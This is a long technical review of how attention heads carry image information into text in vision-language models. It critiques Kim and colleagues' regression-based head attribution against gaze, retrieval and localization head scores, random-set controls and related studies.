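The Shapley value is a least-squares solution too, as Charnes and colleagues showed in the 1980s. The fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, and it gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 1,024 heads, the single-head coalitions together get about 192 times the total weight of the 256-head coalitions.

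Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear way of scoring players is the solution to some least-squares problem. This weakens Hammer and Holzman's earlier suggestion that the link with linear approximation is a new reason to prefer the Banzhaf index. It also means that getting head attribution's scores from a regression is no reason to prefer them to other scores. The case for them has to rest on the choice of ablated models, and Kim and colleagues choose theirs because the resulting rankings work well.

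### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient means that reconnecting the head to the image lowers π on average. If the estimate is accurate, the head must lower the answer's logit in at least some states. But a coefficient can also fall slightly below 0 for other reasons. The standard error is around 0.0016, so without a penalty to set them to 0, many heads with no effect would get small negative estimates by chance. If every run ablates the same number of heads, the shared constant can also move the weakest heads' coefficients below 0.

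A head with a clearly negative coefficient lowers the logit of the answer, either directly or through later components. It doesn't necessarily raise the logit of a wrong answer, and doing only that wouldn't make its coefficient clearly negative. If the answer is "dog" and a head adds 2 to the logit of "cat" but changes nothing else, the adjusted logit of "dog" hardly moves, so the head's coefficient is near 0.

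Kim and colleagues don't discuss negative coefficients, but Shah and colleagues found negative scores useful for repairing errors in image classifiers. Their ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Using the same editing procedure as for the chain-link fences, they corrected the label by ablating the three filters whose scores on this photograph were most negative relative to their scores on other photographs. They repeated this separately for every photograph in the ImageNet validation set that the model got wrong, and could fix each error with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy.

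The same procedure worked on groups of images. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on a set where half of the aeroplane pictures contained a small blue square. Adding the square to test pictures lowered the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 components raised its accuracy on those pictures to 84%. Negative scores can therefore point to components that suppress the right answer. Head attribution's main experiments use only photographs whose subject the model names correctly, so they leave out the cases where such heads would matter most.

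### Measuring interactions between heads

Interactions explain most of what the linear formula misses, and an experimenter can estimate some of them from the runs already collected. For heads A and B, game theorists define the interaction as

$$I_{AB} = \bar\pi(\text{both on}) - \bar\pi(\text{only A on}) - \bar\pi(\text{only B on}) + \bar\pi(\text{neither on})$$

where each average is over the states of all the other heads. It is −1 where either head suffices and 1 where the model needs both. (The signs are the reverse of those for removing heads, because this formula counts what the heads add.)

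A pair's interaction index is also a regression coefficient. Hammer and Holzman extend their result from linear formulas to formulas with a term for every pair, and Marichal and Mathonet do the same for unequal probabilities. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) shows that a fit using only the chosen variables gives the same index as the full fit, so each pair can have its own small regression. Fitting all 523,776 pairs at once to 8,000 runs by ordinary least squares is impossible, because there would be far more coefficients than data points.

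The precision of such an estimate depends mainly on the roughly 500 training runs in which both heads are on. If the experimenter first subtracts the linear formula's predictions, and π has the same invented spread as before, the standard error of one interaction is roughly 0.004. An interaction of 0.01 between two heads chosen in advance would therefore be barely detectable. In a search through all the pairs, chance alone would produce estimates of nearly 0.02, so only larger ones would be distinguishable from chance. Restricting the search to the 50 heads with the largest coefficients leaves 1,225 pairs, but it would miss heads that have low coefficients because their partners are usually off.

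Pairwise interactions also depend on the ablation ratio. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a three-member committee that decides by majority. The interaction between two members is $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the probability that the third is present. For a model that needs any two of three heads, the interaction between two heads is 0.5 at $q = 0.25$, so they look like complements, but −0.5 at $q = 0.75$, so they look like substitutes. Both descriptions are accurate for the models they average over, because the model needs both heads when the third is off, as it usually is at $q = 0.25$, but only one of them when the third is on, as it usually is at $q = 0.75$.

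Adding pair terms also changes what the single-head coefficients mean. The formula $x_A + x_B - x_A x_B$ reproduces the either-suffices model exactly, but its coefficient for A is 1, which is the effect of A when B is off, rather than the average effect of 0.75. Using $x_A - q$ and $x_B - q$ as the variables makes the coefficient equal to the average effect again.

A closer fit can even be misleading about individual heads. Hammer and Holzman take a function that is 1 when three variables are all on and 0 otherwise. Switching on a variable never lowers this function, but the best fit with pair terms at $q = 0.5$ predicts that switching on one variable while the other two are off lowers the output by 0.25. The linear fit gives all three variables positive coefficients, although its total error is larger.

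## Testing whether the ranking finds the heads the model uses

A high $R^2$ shows that the coefficients predict π(x) for random patterns, but not that the top-ranked heads are enough to produce the answer or that the model fails without them. Kim and colleagues test both directly by switching heads on or off in the order of their coefficients.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The faithfulness test starts with every head ablated, so π is 0. The experimenter reconnects the head with the largest coefficient for this photograph, then the next largest, and so on until π exceeds 0.8. The value of π at each step is the faithfulness of the heads connected so far. For the dog photograph, where the adjusted logit ranges from 8 to 20, the test stops when the logit passes 17.6.

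The completeness test starts with every head intact and ablates heads in the same order until π falls below 0.2, which is an adjusted logit of 10.4 for the dog. This π is the completeness of the ablated heads, and despite the name, a low value is good. If $x$ is the pattern with only the selected heads on, faithfulness is $\pi(x)$ and completeness is $\pi(\mathbf{1}-x)$.

A ranking is better if it needs fewer heads. The count is a minimum only for that ranking, and a different set of heads could be smaller. For example, if two heads are copies of each other, a sensible ranking puts both near the top, even though the second adds nothing to faithfulness once the first is on.

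Kim and colleagues compare head attribution with a random order, with single-head ablation scores and with image attention weights, which researchers often take as a sign that a head matters. They compute a head's image attention weight as

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{txt}}}\sum_{i \in \text{txt}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{img}} a_{ij}$$

The inner sum is the share of attention that text token $i$ puts on the image, and the outer sum averages this share over all text tokens. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the image at half the text tokens, and none at the others, gets 0.3.

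Head attribution needed the fewest heads on both tests in all ten models. Kim and colleagues show the counts only in plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with later work. They also varied the thresholds for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 0.5 to 0.9 for faithfulness and from 0.5 down to 0.1 for completeness. Stricter thresholds required more heads, but head attribution needed the fewest at every threshold.

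They also refitted the regression for LLaVA-1.5-7B with ablation ratios from 12.5% to 87.5%. The rankings from ratios above 50% needed fewer heads than those from lower ratios, and differed little from one another. The toy models predict this if substitutes are common, because at low ratios the coefficients approach the single-head scores. The penalty could also contribute. If reconnecting a head changes π less at low ratios, the same penalty sets more coefficients to zero and leaves those heads unranked. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

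### Why completeness takes more heads

Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap was wider in larger models. If the heads' contributions were additive, the two counts would be equal, because the top heads alone would reach 0.8 exactly when the remaining heads alone fell to 0.2. The gap is therefore direct evidence that heads interact, regardless of the regression's $R^2$.

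It also shows which kind of interaction dominates. In an invented example, the top 100 heads alone reach 0.8, but the other 924 still reach 0.5 when those 100 are off. The two scores add up to 1.3, more than the full answer's 1, so the groups' contributions must overlap. If any one of five heads suffices, faithfulness requires one head and completeness requires all five. If the model needs all five together, faithfulness requires all five and completeness requires one. The larger count for completeness means that heads that can replace each other outweigh heads that must work together, which fits the small single-head scores.

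Kim and colleagues conclude that the model may use redundant heads to make the transfer robust. But the counts, like the coefficients, can't distinguish redundancy from self-repair, and the experiment doesn't show that robustness is the reason for the duplication.

Errors in the ranking probably widen the gap too. Faithfulness depends on the top of the ranking, where the coefficients are large and precise, but completeness requires finding nearly all the substitutes, including those whose coefficients are too small to rank reliably. The completeness test therefore uses many steps on heads that do nothing.

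This may also explain part of the trend with model size, which Kim and colleagues attribute to redundancy that grows with the model's complexity. LLaVA-1.5-13B has 1,600 heads but gets no more runs per photograph than the 7B model, so its coefficients are less precise. It would also need more heads on both tests even if the same share of its heads were redundant as in the 7B model. Dividing each count by the number of heads in the model would be a simple first check.

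### What the tests favour

The faithfulness test favours the regression in one respect. It evaluates models with up to a few hundred heads connected, which are much closer to the models in the regression's training runs than to the nearly intact models used to compute single-head scores.

The completeness result partly answers this objection. That test starts from the intact model, and its first step is the measurement behind a single-head score. Ranking heads by head attribution still brings π below 0.2 with fewer heads turned off. But by the time π is that low, many heads are off, so the model is again in the kind of state used to fit the regression.

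Both tests also use the same photograph, logit and averaged keys and values as the fit. If the averages damage the computation unnaturally, the coefficients will include that damage, and predicting it will improve their test results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that this is a practical worry. They compared seven studies that identified circuits (small sets of components said to perform a task) in language models, and no two used the same ablation procedure. Varying the procedure on known circuits often changed the faithfulness scores significantly, and they conclude that such a score depends on the procedure as well as the circuit. Rerunning Kim and colleagues' tests with values from another photograph, while keeping the rankings fixed, would show how far the result depends on averaging.

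The comparison with attention is also less demanding than it could be, because a more selective attention score might do better. Image attention weight counts attention to any part of the image from any text token. Kim and colleagues' token-level experiments suggest that image information enters at only a few of the roughly 20 text positions, so most of the average comes from positions that hardly matter.

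### Scores based on where a head looks

More selective scores count only attention from chosen positions to the relevant part of the picture. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* writes most of them in a common form, whose simplest version is

$$\text{score} = \text{average over images of}\;\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\;\sum_{j \in T} a_{ij}$$

$Q$ is the set of positions whose attention the score uses, and $T$ is the set of image tokens in a target region. Image attention weight is the special case where $Q$ contains every text token and $T$ contains every image token.

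Visual retrieval heads are the heads with the highest scores when the model has to draw a box around a described object. $T$ is the object's true box, and $Q$ is the output tokens in which the model writes its own box. Masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The masked model still wrote well-formed boxes, but put them in the wrong place. This version of the score was chosen from eight because masking its heads hurt performance most on the RefCOCO benchmark, so comparisons with earlier head sets on RefCOCO favor it. Masking its heads also hurt performance on four other benchmarks and across eleven models.

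Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention moves with the question. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is the attention that the last prompt token puts on the panel being asked about, averaged over the six questions and 500 strips. They then forced the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads to attend to one chosen panel. A language model judged that the answer matched that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Forcing random heads to attend to the chosen panel didn't redirect the answer, and forcing all 1,152 made the output meaningless.

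The earlier Yonsei paper's method for finding localization heads doesn't require a target region. Kang and colleagues kept the heads in which the last text token put enough attention on the image (at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). They ranked these heads by how often, over 1,000 image-text pairs, each was among the ten whose attention was most concentrated in a few compact patches. The attention maps of three heads were enough to draw boxes with 86.5% accuracy on one part of RefCOCO. This shows that the maps contain the object's location, but not that the model uses those heads to answer.

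The three kinds of score can select very different heads. Gandikota and Bau compared the top 100 gaze heads, the top 100 localization heads, and the top 100 heads chosen for unusually high image attention, and found only 13 heads in all three sets. Head attribution may well select different heads too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, neither of the two leading localization heads (layer 14, heads 24 and 13) is among the top five by coefficient in any of the three example photographs for which Kim and colleagues list heads. Gandikota and Bau also found no comparably steerable set of gaze heads in the LLaVA family, which supplies four of the ten models in the head attribution study.

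A score based on attention to the right part of the image may also find only the heads that carry out one step of a longer process. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) sorted heads by their role in a different task and checked them against the published gaze ranking. The top 100 heads in that ranking included 23 of the 32 heads that read the relevant part of the image, but only 4 of the 16 relay heads and none of the 16 language heads.

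### Twelve attention scores and many random sets

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how much such results depend on the details of the score. They varied three things in Qwen3-VL-8B:

- The question was either ordinal ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck.").
- The score read attention from the last prompt token, the question's tokens or the generated answer's tokens.
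- The images were strips of comic panels or strips of COCO photographs.

This gives twelve scores, including the one used to identify gaze heads and two versions of the one used to identify visual retrieval heads. For each score, the top 100 heads from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common. The median overlap was 84 heads after changing the images, 55 after changing the type of question, and 49 after changing the token positions where attention was measured. A list of "visual heads" therefore depends partly on the question and token positions the researcher chose.

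Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether the model depends on each set of heads (necessity) and whether redirecting those heads' attention controls the answer (steerability). Neither property implies the other. For example, when a set of heads is forced to attend to one spot, the model's answer might shift to match that spot, even if the model answers just as well without those heads.

To test necessity, the researchers gave the model an ImageNet photograph and a four-option question, "Which of the following is shown in this image?" They masked the selected heads' attention to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct letter fell. They repeated this with a photograph that showed none of the options and subtracted the second fall from the first. For one set of heads, masking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 on the matching photograph, a fall of 0.112. On the unrelated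 photograph the probability rose by 0.013, so the necessity score is 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

The steerability test uses four photographs in a two-by-two grid. It forces the selected heads to attend to the photograph that matches the right answer, then to one that matches a wrong answer, and measures the difference in the right answer's probability between the two cases.

They compared every set with at least 20 layer-matched random sets. If a score selects seven heads in layer 20, each matched set contains seven other heads from layer 20. Heads that move image information tend to be in particular layers, so random sets drawn from the whole model would be too easy to beat.

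| Question, and where the score reads attention | Necessity | Necessity, region test | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last prompt token (gaze heads) | −0.009 / −0.002 | 0.004 / 0.001 | −0.003 / 0.159 |
| Ordinal, question tokens | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.194 / 0.222 | 0.139 / 0.169 |
| Ordinal, answer tokens | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.226 / 0.268 | 0.033 / 0.073 |
| Referring, last prompt token | 0.002 / −0.002 | 0.005 / 0.007 | −0.303 / −0.132 |
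| Referring, question tokens (visual retrieval heads) | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.381 / 0.333 | 0.173 / 0.148 |
| Referring, answer tokens (visual retrieval heads, preferred version) | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.247 / 0.181 | 0.078 / 0.102 |

In each cell, the first number is for heads found on comics and the second is for heads found on COCO photographs. The region test is a separate experiment on 120 grids that hides either the target photograph or another photograph of the same size from the selected heads, so any general damage from masking cancels out. The largest possible value in the region test was 0.716.

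### Which heads the model needed

The necessity scores depend mostly on which tokens' attention is used to compute the discovery score. Sets found from the question's tokens scored 0.083 higher on average than sets found from the last prompt token. The two strongest sets, from referring questions, scored higher than all 250 of their layer-matched random sets. The random sets averaged close to 0, and the strongest sets were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random mean.

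The large number of random sets makes small p-values possible. Kadir and Sonntag compute the p-value as $(b+1)/(R+1)$, where $R$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is how many of them score at least as high as the selected set. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which is no longer significant after correcting for testing twelve scores. With 250, it is 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

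They also checked whether masking simply damages the model. They masked sets of heads likely to cause general disruption, such as the heads that attend most to text, three whole layers, or 400 random heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025. On a question the model could answer from text alone, masking the image attention of the strongest COCO set had almost no effect.

The 100 heads with the most attention to the image scored −0.002, no better than their random sets. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding, from a different model, task and intervention, that image attention weight is a poor guide to importance. Kadir and Sonntag use attention knockout, which puts extra weight on text. The result suggests that this extra weight does not explain the necessity scores. If it did, these 100 heads should have scored high, because knockout distorts such heads most.

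But the strongest sets of heads also come from attention scores. These scores can find heads that the model needs if they measure attention from suitable positions and count only attention to the relevant region. Kim and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that head attribution outperforms a crude attention score, but it is still unknown whether it outperforms a well-designed one.

The zeros in the table need to be interpreted with some caution, because the test measures probabilities and the unmasked model was already at 0.995. If the right letter leads a single rival by 8 logits and masking reduces the lead to 6, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Gaze heads could therefore contribute to the answer's logit and still score about 0 on necessity. A test on π, which uses a logit scale, would be more sensitive to such contributions.

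The multiple-choice format may also affect which heads matter. The effect of the strongest COCO set came entirely from masking at the text positions between the image and the last token, which hold the question, the options and the chat template. Masking there had an effect of 0.140, while masking at the last position alone had an effect of 0.000. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the possible answers shifts image information towards the text route. Kim and colleagues' prompt lists no options, so different heads could matter for it.

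The main necessity result also holds in other models, although the size of the effect varies. Heads found from referring questions and the question's tokens scored 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B, above all 20 random sets in each. Qwen2-VL-7B is also one of Kim and colleagues' ten models, so it is well suited to comparing the two approaches. The weakness of last-token scores is less general, since a last-token set in Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.223, about as high as the other sets.

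### Why one random set is not enough

None of the twelve sets steered the model better than its layer-matched random sets. The random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing with only one could make almost any selected set look effective or ineffective. Kadir and Sonntag point out that the gaze head study compared its heads with one random set of 100, and the visual retrieval head study with one random set of 20.

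This means that a single random set can't show that steering is specific to gaze heads. It doesn't overturn the 83.1% result, which came from free-text answers about comics, because Kadir and Sonntag measured letter probabilities on grids of photographs. On 11 other tasks, the top 20 heads by gaze score had a steering score of 0.139, and a layer-matched random set (again a single set) scored 0.102, or 73% of that.

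Strong steering may hide a real difference. All these tests added 10,000 to the matching scores of the chosen region and subtracted it elsewhere in the image, which forces each head's attention within the image onto that region. In a small pilot that used 3 instead of 10,000, the two strongest sets for necessity reached 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The pilot had only five random sets for each, so it is more a reason to repeat the experiment at weaker settings than a result.

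### The missing controls for head attribution

Kadir and Sonntag mention head attribution only briefly, as a method that scores each head's contribution instead of where it attends, and don't test it. Their controls still point to gaps in the 2025 validation by Kim and colleagues, who describe their random baseline only as heads "selected randomly" and don't mention repeated draws or matching by layer. The heads they rank as most important are mostly in the middle and later layers, so some of the advantage over random heads could come from finding the right layers rather than the right heads within them. Kim and colleagues also don't compare against random sets matched on image attention, or test whether ablating their top heads harms answers that don't depend on the image.

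Faithfulness and completeness have advantages over the newer tests because they use averages instead of knockout, measure logits instead of a nearly saturated probability, and compare the ranking with single-head ablation as well as attention. Adding the missing controls would also take little compute. The fitting data already contain 10,000 random patterns per photograph with about 256 heads connected, so an experimenter could compare the top 256 heads with these patterns without any new random runs. The patterns aren't matched by layer, but testing 250 layer-matched sets for each of the 200 photographs would take 50,000 runs, or roughly 4 GPU hours at the speed of the main experiment.

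## What the method found in ten models

The heads that matter most for naming the main object are generally in the middle and later layers, though the exact layers vary between models. Kim and colleagues found this by counting how often each head belonged to the smallest set of top-ranked heads that raised faithfulness above 0.8 for a photograph. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the top five heads for each of three example photographs all lie between layers 14 and 20.

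Early heads in the LLaVA models get low coefficients even though they put a lot of attention on the image. Kim and colleagues suspect that these heads add little because the vision encoder has already processed the image. The method could also lower their coefficients, because it gives no credit for information that all photographs share and little credit to heads that work only together with later ones.

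### Shared and specialised heads

Some heads belong to the top-ranked set for nearly every photograph, and others for only a few. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues took every head whose coefficient exceeded 0.1 for at least one photograph and listed its coefficients for all the photographs. They then grouped heads with similar lists by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They found two main groups, heads that the model uses consistently and heads that it uses for particular objects. But the last step of the clustering always merges two groups, so it would produce two even if heads ranged smoothly from general to specialised.

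They also used the logit lens, which translates a head's output into scores for words, on the top five heads for the three example photographs. The table gives some of the highest-scoring words, with a dash where a head was not in the top five.

| Layer, head | Dog | Boat | Donut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 29 | nature, safari, species | fish, boat, water | chef, toast, the Chinese character for food |
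| 15, 22 | dog, fetch, water | – | baker, bread, pie |
| 20, 5 | dog, dogs | – | bread, cookies, pie |
| 17, 18 | – | boats, ships, vessels | cookies, round, drums |
| 14, 26 | owner, portrait, word fragments | – | – |
| 16, 4 | camera, animal, image | – | – |
| 17, 9 | – | boat, floating, dock | – |
| 18, 12 | – | water, fish, ocean | – |
| 20, 12 | – | boat, ship, vessel | – |
| 17, 30 | – | – | cookie, bread, baker |

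Head 5 in layer 20 outputs "dog" for the dog photograph and words for baked goods for the donut photograph, so it seems to carry information about whatever the picture shows. Head 29 in layer 14 is in the top five for all three photographs, but its output is closer to the setting or the general category than to the object's name.

None of the five lists for the donut includes the word "donut". The heads supply something like "sweet baked thing", and other components presumably narrow it down. The adjusted logit counts this general evidence as support for "donut". Three photographs are too few to show how common each kind of output is. Kim and colleagues also say that some influential heads have no readable output.

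They suggest that the image tokens have partly turned into words before the heads read them. Neo et al. found some support for this by applying the logit lens to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. In the best layer for each of 170 photographs, an average of 23.7% of the tokens on the object decoded to the object's name. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B was 6.5%. But the best layer in LLaVA-1.5 averaged around layer 26, later than any head in the table, so the heads read image tokens that have at most partly turned into words.

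### Attention weight as a guide to importance

Plots of each head's coefficient against its image attention weight showed no clear relationship in any of the ten models. This matters because other researchers use attention to the image as a measure of contribution. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) defines a "visual attention ratio" for each head and takes a higher ratio to mean that the image tokens contribute more. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) still interprets attention weight this way.

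The plots don't quite test that practice, because the visual attention ratio uses only the token the model is generating, while Kim and colleagues average over every text token.

Pooling the layers could also hide a relationship between attention and contribution. Early heads in the LLaVA models have high attention but coefficients near zero, which would weaken the overall correlation even if, within layer 17, the heads that attend most to the image also contributed most. Computing the correlation separately for each layer would settle this without any new runs.

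### Similar objects, similar coefficients

Kim and colleagues next asked whether LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the same heads for photographs of the same kind of object. They chose objects that the model had named correctly in at least 10 photographs, selected up to 15 photographs of each, and ran head attribution on every photograph, which gave each one a list of 1,024 coefficients. To see which lists were similar, they plotted each list as a point using t-SNE (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008).

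t-SNE gives each pair of photographs a similarity $p_{ij}$, based on the distance between their coefficient lists, and a similarity $q_{ij}$, based on the distance between their points on the page. It then moves the points to reduce the mismatch

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The sum grows sharply when two photographs with similar coefficients end up far apart, but much less when dissimilar photographs end up close together. Photographs that are close together on the page therefore usually have similar coefficients, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little. With some settings, t-SNE shows clusters even in random data.

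The points clustered by object, even though the objects' size and position varied between photographs. Clusters for objects in the same broad COCO category, such as animals or food, also tended to be near each other. Kim and colleagues found similar clustering in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. t-SNE isn't given the objects' names, so clusters that match them are unlikely to be due to chance. The plot doesn't show how strong the pattern is. A simple way to measure this would be to count how often a photograph shows the same object as the photograph with the most similar coefficients.

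Kim and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the image governs which heads the model uses. The clusters could also arise because the method scores each photograph on its own answer, recording the logit of "dog" for dog photographs and the logit of "pizza" for pizza photographs. A head whose output tends to raise "dog" will get a high coefficient for all the dog photographs, partly because of the word chosen for scoring. Words with related meanings often have similar columns in the unembedding matrix, so this could also bring cat photographs close to dog photographs. Scoring the same dog photographs on "animal" as well as "dog" would help separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the word.

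### Other styles, prompts and models

Photographs of the same object often share a background. Boats are usually on water, and donuts are often on plates. Kim and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 300 images from DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, sketches and clip art of the same kinds of object. The coefficients again clustered by object across the three styles, and head attribution still needed fewer heads than ranking by attention or by single-head ablation. Texture, colour and probably background are therefore unlikely to explain the clusters. A sketch of a dog still shares its outline with a real dog and leads to the same answer word, so either of these could still explain them.

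To check that the pattern doesn't depend on the question's wording, the researchers asked ChatGPT for nine alternatives, such as "Name the primary element in the photo, limiting your answer to one word." They ran each on 40 photographs and used cosine similarity to compare the coefficients with those from the original prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when the lists have no overall alignment. The average similarity for each alternative ranged from 0.91, for "In one word, what is the primary focus of the photo?", to 0.97.

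These figures are high, but Kim and colleagues report nothing to compare them with. If many of the same heads have large coefficients for every photograph, the coefficients for photographs of a dog and a pizza could also have a high cosine similarity under the same prompt. Running the same photograph and prompt twice with different random patterns would show how far below 1 estimation error alone brings the similarity.

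Salazar and colleagues reached a compatible result by swapping the vectors at the question's words in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the task was to name a shape, every answer still followed the image tokens with each of four wordings. Rewording the question therefore seems to leave the naming mechanism largely unchanged in two quite different models.

LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT have similar maps of important heads. They share a language model, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the language model partly determines each head's role before it receives an image. But Zhang notes that the LLaVA models in that study also use the same image encoder and similar training data, and either could contribute to the resemblance.

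One of Zhang's side experiments also suggests that a language model doesn't treat an image just like a description. Zhang gave LLaVA-1.5-13B's original language model detailed captions in place of images. Information from the captions reached the last position directly in the lower layers, but almost no image information did in the vision-language model.

### Where image information enters the text

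A head's coefficient doesn't show which text positions the head writes to. To find out, Kim and colleagues first reduced each model to the top-ranked heads that reach 0.8 faithfulness for a given photograph, and left every other head ablated. Call this on/off pattern $x^*$. They then cut one text position at a time off from the image in the remaining heads, again by substituting averages, and calculated

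$$\Delta\pi_i = 1 - \frac{\pi(x^* \text{ with position } i \text{ cut off})}{\pi(x^*)}$$

A value of 0.05 means that the reduced model loses 5% of its normalised logit.

The prompt ends with "ASSISTANT:", which marks the start of the model's reply. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the tokenizer splits this into "A", "SS", "IST", "ANT" and the colon. Cutting off the colon had the largest effect, and "A" and "IST" also mattered. Cutting off any single word of the question made almost no difference. The other models showed the same pattern, with the effects at the role tokens (those that mark the model's turn) and the final token.

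Next, Kim and colleagues kept the image connected only at positions where $\Delta\pi_i$ was above 0.05. The table shows how much of the reduced model's logit remained.

| Model | Share of $\pi(x^*)$ kept |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 0.94 ± 0.15 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.93 ± 0.07 |
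| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.93 ± 0.04 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.82 ± 0.14 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.82 ± 0.10 |

These shares are relative to a reduced model that had already lost up to a fifth of its normalised logit, so keeping 0.82 of a model at 0.8 leaves about 0.66 of the image's full effect. The largest model in each family keeps the least. Several positions that each fall below the 5% threshold could easily account for a loss of 18%, so larger models may spread information from the image over more of the text.

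Kim and colleagues infer that the meaning of the question moves to the role tokens first, and that heads then retrieve the image content relevant to it. This is plausible, since information at those positions must direct the heads to the main object. But their experiments cut positions off from the image, not from the question, so they don't measure the order of the two steps.

Cutting off one position at a time also has the weakness of single-head ablation. Several words of the question could carry the same information, so cutting off one of them may change little. The second experiment shows that the model can manage with only the role tokens and the final token connected, but Kim and colleagues don't report whether it could also manage with only the question connected.

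### Which parts of the picture the heads read

Kim and colleagues also ran the regression on image tokens instead of heads. They kept the reduced set of heads and the important text positions, and again used 10,000 runs per photograph, ablating a random 75% of the image tokens in each. They did this only for the LLaVA models, whose image tokens correspond to places in the picture.

Most of the tokens with large coefficients lay on the main object, but only a few of the object's tokens mattered. Some background tokens also had large coefficients. Kim and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder may store information about the whole picture in these tokens, or that the language model may use them as storage.

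Experiments by Neo et al. give some reason to doubt that the vision encoder is responsible. They replaced image tokens with an average before the tokens entered LLaVA-1.5's language model, then measured how many correct identifications became wrong. When they replaced the roughly 33 tokens on or next to a small object, the identification became wrong in 72% of descriptions and 87% of answers to questions such as "What is on the bed?" When they replaced the roughly three tokens whose vectors were unusually large, which researchers think may hold information about the whole image, it became wrong in only 5% and 3%.

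The two interventions also act at different points, which may explain the background tokens' contribution. Neo et al. removed the object's tokens at the start, so no later token could copy from them. Kim and colleagues changed only what the heads read and left the processing of the image tokens intact. By layer 14, some information about the dog could have moved from the dog's tokens to background tokens later in the sequence. Repeating the regression with the replacement at the model's input would show how much the background tokens contribute on their own.

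In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the coefficients of image tokens had a correlation of 0.70 with attention. Kim and colleagues say this explains why some methods can speed up a model by discarding image tokens that receive little attention. But unlike the attention maps those methods normally use, theirs includes only the selected heads and text positions, and weights each head by its coefficient and each position by its $\Delta\pi_i$. Even then, attention accounts for only about half of the variation in the coefficients (0.70 squared is 0.49), and many tokens with high attention contribute little.

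### Evidence for a route through the question

Zhang came to a different conclusion about the text positions, using attention knockout in windows of nine layers on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The test set had about 5,500 questions of six types, which the models mostly answered correctly. Stopping the last position from attending to the image made almost no difference for most question types, but stopping it from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%.

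Cutting the question off from the image lowered the probability far more, by about 60% on average when the window covered the lowest layers and by a further 21% or so around layer 10 for four of the six types. Zhang concluded that the question's tokens first receive information about the whole image, then about the relevant object, and finally pass the result to the last position. Smaller LLaVA models gave similar results.

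*What's in the Image?* (2024) also found that the prompt's tokens play a large part when a model describes an image. The model failed completely when these tokens could not attend to the image. When only theLATER generated words were blocked from attending to it, the description still reached an F1 score of 0.4 (a measure that combines how many of the image's objects a description mentions with how many of the objects it mentions are really there).

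Neo et al. found more evidence of a direct route. On 100 questions about objects, they stopped the last position in LLaVA-1.5 from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. The model kept 82% of its performance when they blocked this attention in the middle-to-late layers, and 67% when they blocked it in all layers. So the last position does read directly from the object's tokens, but it can get much of the same information through other positions.

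### Does the task explain the disagreement?

Kim and colleagues' prompt asks "What is the main object in the image?", while three of Zhang's six question types offer two answers to choose from, as in "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" Other types ask where something is or what two things have in common. In two of the types with a choice, Zhang found that around layer 10 the image information went to the correct option but not to the wrong one. The last position also depended much more on the options than on the rest of the question. For these questions, then, information that passes through the question goes largely through the listed answers, which Kim and colleagues' prompt doesn't have.

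Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, found the same for video. They asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B to choose which of two Italian sentences, differing in one detail, matched a video. By blocking different parts of the prompt from attending to the video, they found that visual information enters mainly at the two candidate sentences.

Salazar and colleagues provide the best evidence that the task matters, because they changed the task while keeping the method and model the same. They swapped vectors one layer at a time in Qwen3-VL-4B. For naming, swapping the vectors at the question's words had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, the information moved from the image tokens to the question's words in the middle layers, and swapping the vectors at the image tokens had no effect after that.

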